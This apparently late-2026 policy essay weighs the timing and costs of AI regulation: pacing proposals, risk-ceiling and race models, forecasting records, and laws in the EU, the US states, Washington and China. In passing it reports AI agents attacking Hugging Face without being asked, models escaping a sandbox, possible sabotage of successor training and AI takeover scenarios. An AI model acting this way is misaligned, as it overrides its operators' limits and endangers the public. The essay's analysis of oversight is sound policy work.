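Early rules can entrench the leading companies. A compulsory test that costs $5 million would consume half the revenue of a start-up with revenue of $10 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion. Legislators can exempt small companies, and some US laws place their heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million. But *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden.

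Some measures meant to keep AI controllable would concentrate power directly. Barnett suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large cloud companies. That would make chips easier to track but give the cloud companies more control over who can build AI. Amodei, who wants strong public oversight, warns that neither governments nor companies can safely have sole control of very powerful AI.

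Rules can also become obsolete. Several laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Models now also improve by reasoning for longer, so one below the threshold may be more capable than legislators expected. Frazier, who teaches AI law at the University of Texas, also criticises proposals in Utah and Washington that would require chatbot companies to remind users, as often as every hour, that they are talking to AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders help, and users may learn to ignore them. Frazier wants such laws to include sunset clauses and to fund research into whether they work.

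The benefits people lose are harder to count, because nobody can list the inventions that researchers never pursued. Restrictions on AI can also weaken defences, for example by keeping a useful security tool from the engineers who protect a hospital. But these losses vary greatly between measures. A duty to report accidents would do patients almost no harm, while a long halt might delay treatments that would have saved many lives. People can also be cautious about AI without being equally cautious about everything made with it. Amodei, for example, wants stricter rules for frontier models but faster approval for the drugs they help discover, which now typically take seven to eight years to get through regulators.

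### Whether preparing too much is the cheaper mistake

Advocates of early action often argue that preparing too much for advanced AI would do far less harm than preparing too little. Sarma and colleagues examine this argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. If it arrived in the early 2030s and governments were unprepared, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. Governments that prepared in the 2020s would still have useful experts and testing laboratories even if it didn't arrive until 2050.

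They then give the case against this argument. Money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones, and the costs of bad regulation are easy to overlook because they are diffuse and delayed. They also warn that supporters can justify almost any level of spending by citing a small chance of catastrophe to defend each further measure.

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $100 billion. A $10 billion testing programme is worthwhile if it removes at least a tenth of the risk. A restriction that costs the economy $1 trillion is not worthwhile, even if it removes all the risk. But if someone values the catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, the expected loss is $10 trillion, and the same restriction is worthwhile if it removes at least a tenth of the risk. The only difference is the value placed on the catastrophe,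 and people can reasonably disagree about that by a factor of 100 or more.

The argument also depends on preparation reducing the danger, which a badly designed rule may not do. It is therefore fairly strong for inexpensive measures that would be useful in any case, but weak for expensive ones. Sarma and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, recommending investment in technical experts, independent testing, tracking of AI progress and international discussion whatever one believes about when advanced AI will arrive. If a measure makes sense only if advanced AI is near, policymakers should state that assumption when they adopt it, so that officials know when to reconsider it.

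### What the forecasting record shows

People who wanted to wait often expected AI to improve slowly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months generally took six to 18.

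| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
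| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about progress than most forecasters but still gave only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Some other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were nearly right for two of five tests and fairly close for two more. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, which matter for security. The forecast there was 20 percentage points too low.

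These records measure progress rather than harm. Todd points out that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, which Narayanan and Kapoor's view would also predict. Forecasts of catastrophe have no comparable record because no AI catastrophe has happened. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasting next year's test scores well does not show that someone can predict rarer and vaguer events.

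The risk of harm from AI depends on attackers and defences as well as on what a model can do. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50 percent chance that AI will soon be able to help a novice make a biological weapon. If it can, there is a 10 percent chance that someone will try to make one and get the materials, and then a 20 percent chance that the remaining defences will fail. The overall risk is 1 percent. If AI gains the ability sooner than expected, the first estimate becomes 100 percent and the overall risk rises to 2 percent. For the risk to rise further, the forecaster would have to raise one of the other two estimates, and AI test scores give little information about either.

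The record is more useful for deciding when to start preparing. Todd had expected models to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and they came close more than three years early. A government that needed four years to prepare for models that good, and planned around Todd's forecast, would have started in 2026, the year they arrived. Officials who rely on such forecasts should allow for errors of this size. They should also expect forecasters to adjust, as Todd did during 2025, so the next forecast could be too early.

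### How AI compares with encryption

Replacing public-key encryption is a favourable case for early action. AI differs in ways that affect what governments should do and how confident they can be.

| | Encryption | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed mechanism | Yes, for the quantum threat: Shor's algorithm shows which methods would fail | For some dangers, such as cyberattacks; specialists dispute others, such as loss of control |
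| Tested replacement | Yes, though cryptographers are still testing it | No; safeguards help, but none is fully reliable |
| Reversible measure | Mostly: the money is gone, but organisations can change methods again | Reporting and testing, yes; a long halt or new surveillance powers, much less so |
| Who gains from delay | Adversaries, if an organisation puts off protecting itself | Rivals, if a company or country slows its own AI work |

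Specialists agree much more about some AI dangers than others. Bengio and colleagues report that one AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in a competition's software, and that criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in cyberattacks. Compulsory security tests therefore have much better support than measures that assume AI will escape control. But even for cyberattacks, it is unclear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, because engineers can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first.

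The lack of a tested replacement for frontier AI models limits what officials could do in an emergency. When US officials gave their December warning about encryption, described in *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), they could tell people what to use instead. If tests showed that a frontier AI model was dangerous, officials could order the company to withdraw it, but they could not name an equally capable model they knew to be safe. Customers could return to an older model, which might be good enough for many tasks.

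Competition encourages companies to improve their encryption but discourages them from delaying AI models for safety. A bank that replaces its encryption makes its own customers safer, even if its competitors do nothing. A company that delays a model by six months for extra tests may lose customers, and the public may be no safer if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime. Countries face the same problem, which is why Barnett thinks lasting restraint would require international inspections. However, a government can train its own experts, strengthen hospitals' computer systems and require accident reports without waiting for anyone else.

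Governments can apply several lessons from encryption to AI. They can decide when to act based on how long a response would take, instead of waiting for agreement on when the danger will arrive. They can take inventory early by tracking chips and the abilities of unreleased models, much as a bank lists where it uses RSA. They can also have experts attack proposed remedies before anyone depends on them, as cryptographers did with SIKE and Rainbow. The devices that would monitor AI chips are still mostly prototypes, and Barnett says they must withstand attacks by states. If governments attack their own prototypes now, they can find the weak ones before an international agreement relies on them.

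A fixed deadline is harder to set for AI safety than for encryption. The United States could order agencies to replace their key exchange by the end of 2030 because engineers already had a replacement and could check whether an agency had installed it. An order to make frontier AI safe by 2030 would give companies no comparable standard to meet. A government can still set dates for work it knows how to do, such as opening a testing laboratory or giving inspectors access to unreleased models.

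## What slowing AI development could buy, and at what cost

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities advance without necessarily stopping them. Supporters hope to use the extra time to make AI safer. But people would wait longer for any benefits of better AI, and a less careful rival might take the lead.

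### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

Researchers describe the risk of an AI catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is 0.01 a month, it adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of a catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is a little below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in December only if it hasn't happened earlier. Over ten years at the same hazard, the total is 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent.

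In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished danger that builds up over time from danger that comes with each advance. The first, called state hazard, grows the longer people use an existing model, because in any month it might be misused or act against its developers' wishes. The second, step hazard, comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on the size of the advance regardless of how long it takes.

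Slowing down can therefore increase the total danger. Suppose state hazard is 0.005 a month and the advance to the next model adds 0.10.

| Course of action | State hazard | Step hazard | Total | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance over 12 months | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 15% |
| Advance over 24 months, learning nothing about safety | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 20% |
| Spend 12 months on safety research that halves both hazards, then advance over 12 months | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 13% |

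The year of research adds 0.06 of state hazard, so it is worthwhile only if the research removes more than 37.5 percent of the 0.16 hazard that follows. A delay that does nothing to reduce the later hazard increases the total.

### Four ways to slow a company down

A week after the letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes four rules the US government could impose on American companies. They work with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and call their proposals tentative.

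| Rule | Their example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on improving models | All computing power serves outside customers | Leaves no computing power for safety research |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Gains most of its time while models are still weak |
| Lag on the models used for AI research | Only models that finished training nine months earlier | Auditors must recognise AI research when they see it |
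| Limit on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Depends on subjective estimates |

They would start with the simplest rule and work towards the last one, using either the minimum shares or the lag along the way. They are confident that strict pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate programming. Their median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict pacing should begin now, but they all want an immediate trial.

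If companies must publish whatever they count as safety research, auditors don't have to decide what qualifies. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would pay for it alone and share the results with every competitor. But researchers who must publish everything may avoid experimenting on the company's production systems, which would make their work less useful. Lifland and colleagues would start with a minimum of about 5 percent and raise it if the results were good.

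The lag slows a company more if AI greatly speeds up research. People who doubt that AI can do this should expect the rule to slow companies only a little, which may make it easier to agree on. The lag also delays when a model could sabotage the training of its successor.

Lifland and colleagues think the limit on risk would be best if governments could run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's operations over the coming period. A company could lower its estimated risk by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving or choosing a safer but less efficient design.

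Lifland and colleagues' worked example begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. If each company's risk is limited to 1 percent a month, the chance falls to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Three companies at that limit for 18 months produce a total hazard of 0.54, which is equivalent to a 42 percent probability of takeover. Lifland and colleagues call the limit "enormously high". By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

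In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the same group's blog, Westover (2026) argues against requiring auditors to accept a company's argument that a model is safe before the company deploys it, a rule much like the fourth. Nobody yet knows how to make that argument convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might continue much as before, but with official approval. Westover also compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge.

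In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power away from capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by a year. They think the cap alone would most likely not prevent a takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to agree on something more lasting.

### Amodei's change of mind

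In June, Amodei had thought much stricter measures were premature, but in September he called for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, he argued, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents in a security test had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

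His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, AI companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

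Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one, because the models were too weak to show how dangerous models would behave. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable".

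Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it would benefit from a slowdown that preserved the current ranking. This conflict of interest is a good reason for someone else to set the pace, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the race is.

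Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks a slowdown of a year or two would be far too short. Making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. The two disagree mainly about how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

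*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, centers on that unknown. In the paper, a regulator promises that the monthly hazard will stay below a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than a set time late. The second promise is meant to stop a rival from overtaking.

In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later model. The hazard at any moment is (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Computing power doubles every six months, and better models make research faster. At full speed, capability rises slowly for a year and then steeply, so three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the 18-month period.

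The ceiling on the state hazard is 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 for each of three companies. Each capability may arrive up to 12 months late, so development can last at most 30 months. Without protection, the strongest model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, and safety research would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if the company spends all its computing power on it, so the work takes at least 17 months. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take 34 months and no rule could meet both limits. Meeting both requires at least 0.57 times the assumed productivity.

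Gan also describes a policy under which the company can keep both promises. For the first year, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. By the end of that year it has four times as much computing power. It can then develop every capability exactly a year later than it would have at full speed, using 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent, and use the rest for safety. The policy works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed, which Gan calls its productivity bound. At that bound the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario.

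Under the policy, customers would receive no services for the first 30 months. Over five years they would lose only 13 percent of the value of those services, because the models that serve them afterwards are so much better. In the meantime, hospitals and businesses that had come to depend on AI would have to manage without it, and the company would have to survive without paying customers. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the version of the policy with the smallest loss needs only seven and a half months of initial safety work, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value.

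*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines a less strict rule that shifts computing power from customers to safety without delaying any capability. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months' services, and the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. The rule therefore lacks most of the stricter policy's protection.

The timing of a pause also matters. In *Risk Ceilings*, a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety cuts the risk to 15 percent if it begins as soon as AI can automate programming, though the risk still exceeds the monthly ceiling later. Starting even a short pause of this kind after about month 17 increases the risk, because by then the existing model is very dangerous and little later danger remains to prevent. A pause that gives all the computing power to customers, like the AI Futures Project's first rule,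 stops helping about two months sooner.

The 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent, the three companies and the year's delay are all the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements, and its worked example was only an illustration. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Because Gan assumed this effect, the model is not evidence that a year of safety research would help that much. Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10 percent, but the conflict between the two promises does not depend on the 75 percent. A regulator who promises a strict limit on both danger and delay needs evidence about how fast safety research works, which nobody has measured.

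### An adjustable cap on scaling

Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what kind of rule a regulator should use when a company may know more than the regulator. In each period, the company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and the company learns which by using it and by waiting. The company and society agree on which outcomes are better, but the company is more willing to take risks, either because it captures more of the gains or because it bears less of the harm.

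Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax on scale, permanent maximum or more complicated rule has a better worst case than an adaptive speed limit. Under this limit, the regulator works out how far it would itself scale up the technology, given what it knows. It makes that the current maximum and adjusts it as evidence arrives.

Suppose the regulator would allow a new AI agent 1 million users this year and 5 million next year if no problems appear. A company that knows no more than the regulator will go up to the limit each year, which is what the regulator would have chosen. No rule can guarantee a better result, since the company may have no extra information. But if the company discovers a flaw, it may stop at 300,000 users. Because the company is more willing to take risks than the regulator, a danger that makes the company hold back should also deter the regulator, so society gains on average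 when the company does so.

They also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one a regulator never has good reason to replace. This matters because a company might otherwise scale up hoping the regulator will give in.

The result depends on judging rules by their worst case. A company with excellent private evidence that its product is safe must still wait, whereas under a tax it could pay and go ahead. The model also has only one company, which interprets its evidence correctly. A company racing a rival might go up to the limit despite finding a flaw, and society would then lose the benefit of its knowledge. Regulators can count users fairly easily, but a cap on AI capability needs a measure that developers can't manipulate. The theorem gives only the form of the rule, so to set the cap a regulator still needs the disputed probabilities on which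 other models of timing depend.

### Deaths during a delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom asks when developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, would be best for people now alive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine. Superintelligence might provide one, but some people might die waiting for it.

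About 60 million people, or 0.75 percent of the world's 8 billion, die each year. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths if it went well and would kill everyone if it went badly. A year's delay then saves lives on balance if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If a year of safety research cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent, it saves 2.8 billion lives on average, far more than are lost during the delay. But if the risk is 5 percent and the year removes a tenth of it, the research saves 40 million lives on average, fewer than the nearly 60 million lost during the delay.

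Superintelligence looks more attractive when its risks and benefits are measured in expected years of life. Someone who expects to live another 40 years, but could live another 1,000 if superintelligence went well, would gain years on average even if it carried a 50 percent risk of death. This is a stronger argument against giving up superintelligence forever than against delaying it for a year or two. Bostrom finds that it is often best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

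Gan tested a similar idea, that a pause is more useful once there are stronger models to study. In the basic scenario, a 12-month pause works best at the beginning. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn early no longer applies to the strongest models, the pause works best starting in month 9. Starting then leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for starting immediately. On these assumptions, when the pause starts matters far less than whether it happens.

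Bostrom's calculation leaves out people who are not yet born. If their lives count, extinction is vastly worse than a year of ordinary deaths, and even a tiny reduction in risk could justify a long delay. The calculation also assumes that superintelligence would soon prevent most deaths, although new treatments take time to test and distribute. People could also keep using existing models during a pause, perhaps with more computing power than before. Amodei supports pacing even though his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

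### Rivals and verification

Companies may race even when all of them would prefer to slow down. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both wait, 30 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Companies that do the same thing are equally likely to win, but a company that races alone wins 80 percent of the time. One company's expected winnings are then:

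| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company waits** | 45 | 14 |
| **Company races** | 56 | 30 |

Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each expects 30 instead of the 45 it would get if both waited. They could agree to wait, but the agreement will hold only if each is likely enough to catch the other cheating. If a rival detects cheating at once with probability q, and then races too, the cheater can expect 30q + 56(1 − q). This is less than 45 only if q is above about 42 percent.

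Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar reasoning to three companies in the AI Futures Project's scenario. If they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent risk. A common limit on capability research, chosen for their joint benefit, would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. Gan fitted the model to reproduce the 18-month figure, so the 69-month figure is only an illustration. A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Safety audits without a speed limit do not slow the race, since each company still gains as much from speeding up. Gan also cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

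Lifland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips needs audited reports of how companies use their computing power. With unmonitored machines, a company could evade even a rule about which models its researchers may use. Checking compliance may also become harder during a long slowdown, as small hidden clusters become more useful. Chips that companies are not using for capability research would accumulate in the meantime, and Lifland and colleagues warn that progress could be very fast if an international agreement then collapsed.

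US regulators cannot audit Chinese companies without China's consent. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. If China needed only six months, Gan's two promises would require safety research to be at least 0.72 times as productive as Gan assumes, instead of 0.57.

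In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that a few months' lead matters less than the US advantage of about nine to one in AI computing power. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly determines how fast a country can advance, so the United States could slow down and later speed up again. This is a good reply to the fear that any pause would lose the race with China, provided that export controls keep working and that China does not pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate.

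Racing might not preserve the lead either. American companies cannot yet reliably stop a foreign state from stealing their models, so China could obtain a powerful one soon after they built it. Lifland and colleagues think slowing down while improving security could even increase America's effective lead. Lifland would now pause AI research and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without letting China win.

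## How governments have timed their AI rules so far

Limits on the pace of frontier AI are still only proposals, and the rules governments have adopted are much milder. To compare these rules, it helps to ask which harm each one addresses, whether that harm had already happened, when the rule takes effect and how officials can revise it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, the broadest of these laws, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The heaviest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI built into medical devices or lifts. Developers of these systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Some of the harm these duties are meant to prevent had already happened. Dutch tax officials using a risk-scoring algorithm, for example, had wrongly accused thousands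 of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have applied. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the original dates for those duties, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new ones.

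| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices in the original Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Other parts of the Act still began to apply on 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies not to assume that every deadline had moved.

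The EU delayed the duties partly so that companies would first have the technical standards they needed, according to *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, a notice from Denmark's standards body. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", for instance, and a standard would turn that phrase into something an engineer can test. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the EU wanted to simplify the law and reduce the burden on business.

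The EU had in effect set a deadline for a remedy that did not exist yet. US officials published encryption standards before ordering agencies to meet fixed deadlines.

Under the European Commission's first proposal for the delay, in November 2025, the high-risk duties would have begun six months or a year after the Commission confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. The European Parliament and the member states kept only those dates. Companies now know when they must be ready, but people applying for jobs or loans will have to wait until December 2027 for the protection these duties provide, even if the standards are finished a year earlier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendments also banned more practices and gave the EU's AI Office a larger part in enforcement.

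For frontier AI, the rules on general-purpose models matter more. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These rules are mostly precautionary, because few of the harms had occurred on a large scale when the EU adopted the rules. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model or order its developer to recall it. It can also change the computing threshold that defines the most powerful models without a new law, so this part of the Act is fairly easy to update.

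### California's two bills

In 2024, California came close to adopting a law to prevent harms that no AI model had yet caused. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely before training it. The bill would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage.

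Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security". He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on better evidence. He also asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report put much of its emphasis on transparency.

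The following year, the same senator, Scott Wiener, wrote SB 53, which largely took that approach and has been in force since 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and the law protects employees who report dangers. It gives no official the power to approve or block a model. A state department must recommend updates to the main definitions every year, but they take effect only if legislators pass them.

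### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it after negotiating amendments that removed this ban.

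The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require this (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An outside auditor can check whether a company follows its published framework, which a state official cannot do just by reading it. The later date gives auditors time to develop methods and hire staff, but it means audits will start about a year and a half after the signing. A capability that doubles every four months would grow about 23-fold in that time.

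Legislators in all three states acted before an AI catastrophe had occurred, so their laws are anticipatory. But California and New York both considered banning the release of dangerous models and ended up requiring disclosure instead. Legislators agreed more easily on making companies describe a danger than on having the state stop it.

### What Washington has done

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

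1. Companies monitor what their models can do, including whether they hack into systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord created no legal duties, though its text leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord covers unintended hacking, which had happened by then, and biological and chemical attacks, which had not. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

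That day, Trump also signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order set no safety rules.

The White House's "SI Force" has since given frontier developers until 31 December to fulfil the accord's promise to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That is at least a year before the Illinois audits. The accord has no legal force, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline.

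Congress has moved more slowly. In September, senators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But Everett and Gold judged that it was already too late for Congress to act before the November elections (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

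By early December there were three serious proposals, according to Hashim and colleagues: a revised FRONTIER Act, a MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive, and OpenAI supports its outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. MONITOR would require a licence before any release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, the government has more influence over releases than its published rules give it. But companies cannot know how it will use that influence, and a later administration could end the practice without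 a vote.

### Anthropic's draft and the meaning of "imminent"

On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill then before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

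A standard like this can delay action in two ways. First, it can require strong evidence. Suppose that blocking a model would cost the public $20 billion in lost services and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If blocking the model would remove the danger, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 2 percent. But a judge who had to find the catastrophe more likely than not would refuse to block the model until the chance passed 50 percent. Between 2 and 50 percent, the government would be unable to block the model even though doing so would be worthwhile.

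The word "imminent" can cause a further delay. If a danger takes a year to develop and a judge considers it imminent only in the last month, officials have one month to act. That may be long enough to order a company to switch off a model on its own servers, but such an order is no help once the company has published the model's weights.

How long officials would have to wait depends on how judges read "imminent". In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a contaminated-land case, the US Supreme Court accepted that a threat can be imminent if it exists now, even if people will not feel its effects until later. Under that reading, a judge might block an AI model that could already help to make a biological weapon, before anyone was known to be planning an attack. If judges required evidence of a particular attack, they would almost always act too late.

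There is a good case for involving a court, because an official with unlimited power to block models could use it to favour one company or punish another. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this, since Amodei is, in Basu's words, a "MAGA bogeyman". It also has a commercial interest in making models hard to block, and in 2024 it asked California's legislators to limit the state's power under SB 1047 to act before any harm occurred. Congress could keep the court and still allow earlier action, for example by letting officials suspend a release for 30 days on reasonable suspicion and requiring them to persuade a judge to extend the suspension.

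### China's announcement

On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The agency's announcement shows that Beijing wants binding rules before a disaster, but not how strict they will be.

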